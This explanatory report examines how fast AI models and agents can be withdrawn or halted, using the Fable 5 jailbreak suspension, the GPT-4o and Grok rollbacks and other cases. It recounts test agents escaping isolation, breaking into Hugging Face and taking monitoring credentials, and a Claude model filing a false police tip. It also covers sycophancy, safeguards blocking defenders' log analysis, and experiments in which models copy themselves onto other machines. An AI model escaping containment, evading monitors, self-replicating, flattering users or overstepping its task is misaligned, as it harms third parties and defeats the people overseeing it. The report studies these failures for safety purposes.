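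A request normally includes the conversation so far, so any copy of the model can answer it. An AI agent that works for hours is a long series of such requests. A program around the model, often on the customer's computer, carries out each step the model chooses, such as editing a file, then sends back the result and requests the next step. The developer can end the model's part in the work by having the gateway refuse that request, without first finding the session.

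Other companies resell access to hosted models, often through their own gateways. Fable 5, one of the two models Anthropic withdrew, was available from the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. GitHub also offered it in ten places within its coding assistant, Copilot, including several code editors, a website and a phone app (GitHub, 2026).

| Point of control | What the operator can switch off | What is left |
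|---|---|---|
| Menu in an app | The option to pick the model there | Access through the API and other apps |
| Developer's gateway | Requests sent through the developer | Resellers that run the model themselves |
| Reseller's gateway | Requests from that reseller's customers | Access everywhere else |
| Servers | The running copies | The stored weights |
| Storage | The weights, if the operator deletes every file | Any file the operator has lost track of |

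An operator can close the gateway to one model by changing a setting, much like turning off a feature flag. Other models stay available, and the withdrawn model can remain loaded on its servers, ready for use again. A closed gateway is therefore poor evidence that the model's copies have stopped running.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations for defending against cyberattacks. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and blocked anything that looked like help with an attack.

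Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. Officials told Axios that they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details, according to the source. A Politico report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2* describes three calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was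 narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw anything.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

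The order left Americans free to use the models, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. It already blocked users in China, but a user's location doesn't reveal their citizenship. Operators can stop a system for one group only if they already have the information to distinguish that group from others. Partly for this reason, European trading firms have to record which trader or client each order came from. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they now need controls based on nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower stop, but the developer would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people.

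### How long the cut-off took

The best measurement of the cutoff comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word message about once a minute. He published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The API responded just before 9:58 p.m. and rejected the next request at 9:59.

| Channel | Evidence | Time after the order arrived |
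|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic's status page | Announced the suspension at 8:50 p.m. | 3 h 29 min |
| Claude website and Claude Code | Still working for Willison at 9:01 p.m. | 3 h 40 min |
| Amazon's cloud | Announced at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| Anthropic's API | Refused Willison's request at 9:59 p.m. | 4 h 38 min |
| GitHub Copilot | Suspended on 12 June, at an unpublished time | — |
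| Netlify, a reseller | Reported failing requests at 4:25 a.m. on 13 June | 11 h 4 min |

The status-page time comes from IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The two resellers' notices appear in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026). A notice shows when a company told its customers, which can be well before or after the cut-off, so Netlify's customers may have lost the model many hours before Netlify reported it. Willison tested only one account, but Axios also puts the general loss of access at about 10 p.m.

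Anthropic has not explained how it spent the four and a half hours. Its executives were still talking to officials after they learned the order was coming, and they had to work out whether a partial cut-off was possible. Changing the gateway was probably a small part of the delay. Counting from the 1 p.m. phone call, the stop took about nine hours.

Anthropic also announced the suspension on its status page 69 minutes before the API stopped responding to Willison. The delay gave ordinary customers a chance to save their work, but anyone who knew the jailbreak could have kept using it during that time. The government believed the tool was dangerous, and in that case the operator would do better to block access before telling the public.

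Outsiders could check the withdrawal only by sending requests to the models. During the suspension, AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026) reported the results of tests it ran every five minutes on Anthropic's API and on OpenRouter, a reseller. Such tests can confirm that the public has lost access, but not that the servers have stopped running the model. Anthropic said it was disabling the models for customers but did not say whether its American staff kept using them.

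### Running sessions and the fallback

Rezvani (2026), in *Fable 5 / Anthropic and US Gorvernment*, describes losing access to Fable 5 in the middle of a session, while it was working on a product's code. Rezvani first looked for a faulty setting or an expired password, then assumed Anthropic was having an ordinary outage, and only later learned of the order.

Withdrawing this model abruptly risked interrupting work partway through, because its sellers recommended it for long jobs. Google Cloud advertised that agents using it could work for days at a time and delegate tasks to other agents. If such an agent is moving a company's records from one database to another, an abrupt halt can leave some records in each. Anthropic could have refused new sessions and given running ones an hour to finish, but some of the running sessions might have belonged to people the order barred.

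Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model that the order did not cover, but the API did not switch them automatically. It returned an error message, recorded in Willison's log, that Fable 5 was unavailable and users should use Opus 4.8 instead. Programs that called Fable 5 by name therefore failed until someone changed the name. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that other new requests fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically. It gives no source, though Anthropic's apps may well have behaved differently from its API.

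Automatically switching to another model keeps a service running, but it passes half-finished work to a weaker model, perhaps without the customer noticing. It also means withdrawing a model may not stop an agent built on it. The program that carries out the agent's steps still has its instructions and passwords, and it can continue with any other available model.

Moving everyone to one fallback, Opus 4.8, could have overloaded it. IsDown (2026) lists errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 had shown similar errors earlier that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

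### Whether the government had good reason

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. In a post quoted in mjtsai's *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), he argued that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that, according to Sacks, officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

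Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company had written the legal case against its own product. Other critics saw the order as punishment, because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

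Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and Anthropic had seen it reveal only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company also pointed out that nobody has built a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a product, developers would have to stop releasing new models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical evidence.

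A simple rule helps to separate these disagreements. Let C be the cost of pausing the model for a day, D the extra harm that a serious jailbreak would do in that day, and p the chance that this jailbreak is serious. Pausing is worthwhile when

p × D > C

If, hypothetically, pausing a model costs $20 million and a serious jailbreak would do $2 billion of extra harm, the pause breaks even when the chance of that jailbreak is 1%. This is why officials might act before they were sure. But if attackers can get the same help from a model that stays online, the extra harm is close to zero and pausing this one achieves little.

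Later tests support Anthropic on that point. The Amazon report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of line with what the report contained. Anthropic ran the tests and chose the specialist, but the officials quoted in the press offered no technical evidence to the contrary.

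The officials did not have those test results on 12 June, though, and a developer selling a new product has an obvious reason to play down a flaw. Even thezvi, who considers the order foolish, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked and argued afterwards. But if a company always complied, officials could remove a product with a phone call, without giving a reason.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was, whereas stock exchanges settle their limits in advance. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can find them. The proposal could speed up the next decision, but it set no score at which a developer should take a model offline.

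### Getting the models back

The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July and said the cloud resellers would follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock the same day. GitHub also restored it to Copilot on 1 July, according to a GitHub post copied by TraeAI (2026).

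The suspension lasted about 18 days. Restoring access took roughly a day once the government allowed it, so most of the time went on negotiation, testing and a new safeguard. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often, a lasting drawback of the settlement for people who never tried to misuse the model.

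### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without government involvement. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or planning something rash. OpenAI published a timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff had concluded from users' reactions that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

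Detection took about three days, longer than any other stage. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The trial was a poor substitute for one because many people enjoy flattery, and OpenAI had already used user ratings to train the update.

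The rollback took about five times as long as the Fable 5 cut-off because OpenAI had to move a huge number of conversations to another version while people were still using the model, whereas Anthropic only had to refuse requests. OpenAI says it took that long to keep the service stable. A developer that faced a more dangerous fault could refuse requests at once and restore the older version afterwards, but this would cause an outage.

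### xAI's withdrawal of Grok's replies, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software that supplies instructions to Grok's X account. The instructions encouraged Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it answered. The next day, Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler.

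In an apology posted on X on 12 July, xAI said the change had been active for 16 hours, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Staff had noticed the posts that morning. Detection therefore took between 7 and 13 hours, depending on when in the morning they noticed, and deciding on and carrying out the stop took the remaining 3 to 9. Turning off one account's written replies should take minutes, so staff probably spent most of that remaining time investigating and deciding what to do.

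xAI blamed the instructions rather than the model, so it had no need to withdraw the model itself. It removed the faulty instructions and deleted offensive posts from X. Deleting a post doesn't remove the screenshots that other people have taken, and many had been circulating all day. Public replies do their harm as soon as people read them, so a faster stop would have helped Grok's readers more than a thorough clean-up did.

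### Three withdrawals compared

In the table, the count for Fable 5 starts with its release, on the government's view that the model was unsafe from the beginning.

| Withdrawal | Detection | Decision | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | Less than a day | About 24 h | About 5 days |
| Grok's replies on X | 7 to 13 h | Together with delivery, 3 to 9 h | Not published separately | About 16 h |
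| Fable 5 | About 2½ days | Less than a day | 4 h 38 min on the API | About 3½ days |

Users and outsiders helped detect the problem in all of these cases. OpenAI relied on complaints, Grok's posts were public, and Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak. A fault that users liked and nobody else could see might last much longer.

In each case, the company kept the model's weights. The June directive restricted access but did not require Anthropic to delete anything, so Fable 5 could return within a day of the controls ending. OpenAI also needed the older GPT-4o weights for its rollback. Keeping the weights is an advantage for a commercial product, but a government that wanted to remove a model permanently would have to find and destroy every copy of them, including those held by cloud partners.

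The companies also cooperated. Anthropic obeyed an order it considered a mistake, and Amazon revoked access when asked. If a developer had refused, officials would have had to go to court or to each cloud company, and we could infer little from the four and a half hours about how long that might take. None of these models acted to stay online, either. Closing a gateway works well when everything a model does passes through it, but it doesn't stop programs an agent has already started on other machines.

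## Halting AI agents that have left their test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measured hacking ability. Some agents got past the isolation that was supposed to keep them off the internet and looked for the answers on other companies' servers.

An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity in these internal runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, took part without its usual safeguards because the test was meant to show the models' full capabilities. OpenAI controlled the machines that ran the agents, and no customers depended on the agents, so stopping them should have been easier than withdrawing Fable 5 from the public a month earlier.

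### How long the response took

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The time of the last action inside Hugging Face comes from that company's reconstruction, which noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| UTC, July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11th, 04:38 | Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's internal systems |
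| 13th, 14:14 | Last recorded action there, after Hugging Face cut off network access |
| 16th | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19th, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 19th, 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20th | OpenAI finished blocking new runs, began removing what the agents had left behind, and connected them to the break-in |
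| 21st | OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident |
| 23rd | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family |
| 25th | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29th | OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family |

The five stages of stopping time then look like this.

| Stage | From | To | Length |
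|---|---|---|---:|
| Detection | First data extracted from Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 h |
| Decision | Alert | First runs stopped | 5 h 34 min |
| Delivery | First runs stopped | New runs fully blocked | At most about 30 h |
| Clean-up | New runs fully blocked | Last known version shut down | 8 to 9 days |
| Confirmation | Last known version shut down | No published date | — |

Detection and clean-up took more than nine-tenths of the roughly 18 days. Ordering the stop and getting it to the running tests took at most a day and a half. Detection took even longer, eleven and a half days, if counted from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access.

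The decision was fairly quick for an alert that came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. But in those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert. Someone who controls the monitoring tool may be able to hide from it, so a slower response could have left OpenAI with less information.

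Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems sooner, about two and a half days after the first data left them. The break-in ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

However, Hugging Face could only shut the agents out. They were still running at OpenAI, and between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

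### Earlier chances to stop

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

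On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although the other team had seen some of this communication in May.

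The decision to stop took 22 days if measured from the 27 June alert, rather than five and a half hours. As at Knight Capital, staff worked on a fault while the software causing the trouble kept running or soon started again. Their judgement is easier to understand in a hacking test, where agents are supposed to scan and attack machines, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere may look like normal test activity.

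OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It is now writing rules that assign a severity level and a required response to particular behaviours, such as trying to get around a boundary. The rules will also specify who may pause or end a run. However, recognising that an agent has exceeded its task is much harder than detecting a fall in a share index.

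Better monitoring might have helped more than clearer rules. OpenAI later ran records of some of the tests through the automatic reviewer that checks agents in its products, and the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI already had this reviewer but did not use it during the tests, where the models had fewer safeguards and nobody outside the company could see what they were doing. Internal tests have no users to complain, as ChatGPT's users did about GPT-4o, so if the developer isn't watching, the first to notice a problem may be someone the agent has harmed.

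### Two investigations of the same event

For a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out, neither it nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew that the intruder was a system of AI agents, apparently built on software for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight, so it could not tell which developer, if any, could switch them off.

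OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had accessed its data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face.

Stolen credentials connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

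It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the server name or how it interpreted the name. A company's name in an attacker's traffic proves little by itself, since intruders often route their activity through other people's machines. But if Hugging Face had been able to send such details to the large AI developers on 13 July and ask each to check its own tests, OpenAI might have started looking six days earlier. The first alert about the ChainDrop worm likewise went to a company that could not stop the worm.

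### AI tools that refused to help

Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI to work out what the agents had touched. Its log held more than 17,000 actions. Most had failed, according to Fortune (2026), but someone still had to separate those from the ones that had worked. Reviewing 17,600 actions at one minute each would take a person about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading AI models from commercial providers, which it does not name. The analysis required sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

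The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to the refusals. The refusals probably affected the investigation more than the stop, since they came up when Hugging Face began analysing the log. But defenders use an investigation to learn which credentials to replace and which machines to rebuild, so a delay can leave an intruder with a way back in.

Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. But a safeguard based only on the text of a request cannot reliably distinguish a defender from an attacker, because both may paste in the same commands, so the provider has to know who is asking. OpenAI runs a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models, and it added Hugging Face after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Like an emergency account, such access is most useful when a company has arranged and tested it beforehand. Hugging Face advises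 having a capable model ready on machines the company controls, which also works if the provider is down or is itself the source of the attack.

### The version that OpenAI overlooked

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders began cleaning up what the agents had left on its network. They shut down six programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding whole systems, which is slower than deleting what they had found but does not depend on having found everything.

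Finding every copy of the model took longer. Training a large model produces many checkpoints, which are versions of its weights saved along the way. Researchers can run any of them or train new models from them. To stop the model, OpenAI therefore had to find every checkpoint, every model trained from one, and everything that was using any of them.

By 23 July, staff had locked the weights and reported that all such work was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It does not explain what was still left to stop. On 28 July, it told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family. The 28 July statement may have been accurate, since it concerned only one model, but an outsider would have taken it to mean that the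 search was over.

OpenAI describes the overlooked checkpoint as "low-traffic", meaning that it received few requests, and reports no harm from it. The low traffic may be why it was missed. Responders who look for the busiest programs first will find most of the activity quickly, but they may miss a version that people rarely use.

Even a company with good records can easily miss a model checkpoint. Suppose it has 200 checkpoints, and each has a 99% chance of appearing in the records, independently of the others. The chance that the records include all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If each checkpoint instead had a 99.9% chance, the records would be complete about 82% of the time. So even after a report that everything is off, it is worth searching again by a different method, such as checking what every processor is running instead of relying on a list of models.

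OpenAI kept the weights but moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. This goes further than closing a gateway because researchers can no longer start the model on their own. The company can still bring it back. In its account of the response, OpenAI mentions no attempt by the agents to avoid being stopped, so the incident is weak evidence about how long it would take to halt agents that did try.

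### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to check their own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet.

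These runs had already ended, so there was nothing left to switch off, but Anthropic still had to find them to warn the victims. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, but missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across this group in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case in it. That case dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

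Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, though the check relied partly on a Claude model judging the conduct of Claude models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes further, less serious cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and considers the effects minimal.

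Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One of the forms it filled in was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On the night of 18 July, it wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

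Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though the full 81 days is closer to three months. The tip did little damage because the police website had marked it as spam, so it never reached detectives.

A faster kill switch would not have helped here, because Claude had finished as soon as it sent the form. Only blocking the submission could have prevented the police tip. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has built to block actions in more serious cases. It checks for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. Like a circuit breaker, it acts without waiting for a human decision. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it would probably have let the tip through,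 because Claude was supposed to be on the web and was filling in an ordinary form.

Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This prevents such actions without anyone having to recognise each one, but it makes the tests less realistic. The suspension applies only to evaluations, and some of the unintended actions took place while Anthropic was using Claude for other internal work.

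## Copies beyond the developer's reach

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they ran on its own machines. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) points out that AI agents have now broken out of their tests and into other companies' systems, while a full escape remains hypothetical but perhaps near. After a full escape, the model would run on machines its developer does not control.

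Many models already run on machines their developers don't control, because anyone can download an open-weight model. A thief could also take the weights of a hosted model, and an agent could copy a model onto other computers by itself. Worms and botnets are the closest precedent for such copies, although an AI model is much larger than a worm and most copies of open-weight models are legal.

### Lawful and stolen copies

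When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, the machines that had already loaded it stayed broken. The developer of an open-weight model has the same problem with every downloaded copy. It can take down its download page, but it can't make anyone delete the file or install a correction. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that users can, with few resources, remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any extra monitoring.

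Police could treat every copy of Emotet as an infection, but a search for one harmful copy of an open-weight model would also find the same file at companies and universities that use it legitimately. In July, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that the same model could complete every step of copying itself in simplified tests at Anthropic. Deleting every copy of GLM-5.2 would have taken a useful tool away from defenders.

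Open-weight models are also close behind the hosted ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, withdrawing a hosted model because of its hacking abilities delays public access to similar abilities by about half a year.

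A stolen copy is easier to outlaw, since the thief has no right to it and a court can order its seizure. But the thief has a reason to hide it and may live where the court's order has no force. The file also looks harmless and uses no power while nobody runs it. Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet within ten months of losing it, and someone who kept a model's weights on a spare disk could restart it much faster.

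### What a copy needs to run

The main limit on running a large model is memory. Its weights consist of parameters, the individual learned numbers, and the chips have to hold nearly all of them at once. If a model has P billion parameters and stores each in b bits, the weights take up

P × b / 8 gigabytes

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on two Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip with the same memory. The other figures below come from the formula and leave out the extra memory a model needs while it runs.

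| Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | At least 13 H100s at 8 bits, or 7 at 4 bits |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 61 GB | Two H100s in the experiment |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | One A100 in the experiment |
| 9 billion | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | Many ordinary laptops at 4 bits |

The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. Few people own the hardware to run one, and most of it sits in data centres whose owners can cut the power. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 13 of them can draw about nine kilowatts, not counting cooling. An agent would have to rent this much hardware, which means paying and often passing identity checks, or take it from an owner who would probably notice that someone else was using such expensive chips.

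Large models also take longer to copy. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes. The weights that Air and colleagues' agents copied came to about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

Small models avoid most of these limits. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic showing that cheap TV boxes can run capable models. Botnets such as Kimwolf and Aisuru have already infected millions of poorly secured household devices, so a small enough model would have many devices to run on.

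### Whether models can copy themselves

AISI's RepliBench tests cover the abilities a model would need to spread by itself: obtaining computing power, obtaining model weights, copying a model onto new machines and keeping it running there. In AISI's first results, reported in 2025, none of the seven leading models tested could do all of these things.

On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model has to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the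 time.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model on it. The machine had one easily exploited weakness and no further defences. The percentages below exclude runs in which the agent refused.

| Agent | Released | Model it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---:|
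| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | — | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | — | Itself | 33% |

Claude and GPT copied another company's model because they had no access to their own weights. If this happened outside a laboratory, Anthropic or OpenAI could block the agent's access to Claude or GPT, but the copies the agent had already installed would keep running.

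In a separate trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction and left it alone. It spread through three more machines, on three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers ended the trial while the last copy was still working. The trial shows that copies can make further copies, but it gives little evidence about whether they would last, because nobody was trying to remove them. The larger Qwen model's success rate also fell with each machine, from 19% on the first to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

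Other results are broadly similar. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an AI worm that completed about 37% of its attacks and had ready-made tools to help it copy itself. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models tested at Fudan University in Shanghai copied themselves after researchers gave them prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Such prompts make it hard to tell how often models would copy themselves unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

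In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman found that smaller models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if improvement continues at the same rate, and think self-spreading ones may be possible soon afterwards. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps, so models could take longer to master real devices.

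### What has changed since 2024

In November 2024 the evaluator METR published an analysis of how rogue AI agents might multiply and acquire resources. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations.

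AI companies also lowered the priority of autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic weakened this to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not hold up a release. When METR wrote its analysis, nobody had shown a model breaking into a machine and installing a working copy of itself. Researchers have since shown this, so replication deserves its own test again, even if general ability predicts it fairly well.

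80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's later work on whether models could start running unauthorised copies on AI companies' own computers. Such copies would have access to powerful chips, but the company could switch those chips off, as OpenAI did in July.

### Slow for a worm, fast for a takedown

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on household devices to double in a matter of days. If doubling took three days, the copies would spread about 30,000 times more slowly than Slammer did. A single copy would still become a million in about 60 days if it found enough devices.

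To outpace this worm's spread, defenders would have to remove at least half of its copies every three days. Botnet takedowns and the warrants for them have often taken months to prepare, and owners clean their own machines far more slowly. People would have time to notice and discuss a worm like this, but a takedown at the usual pace would come too late.

The usual methods of stopping a worm might not work on an AI worm either. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each copy had its own weights and instructions and needed nothing else from outside, so there was no command server to seize. An AI model could also try something else when one approach failed, unlike WannaCry's copies, which all made the same fixed check. In Anthropic's tests, a model with only nine billion parameters got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. An AI worm might adjust itself on each machine, whereas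 Conficker's creators had to rewrite their worm themselves.

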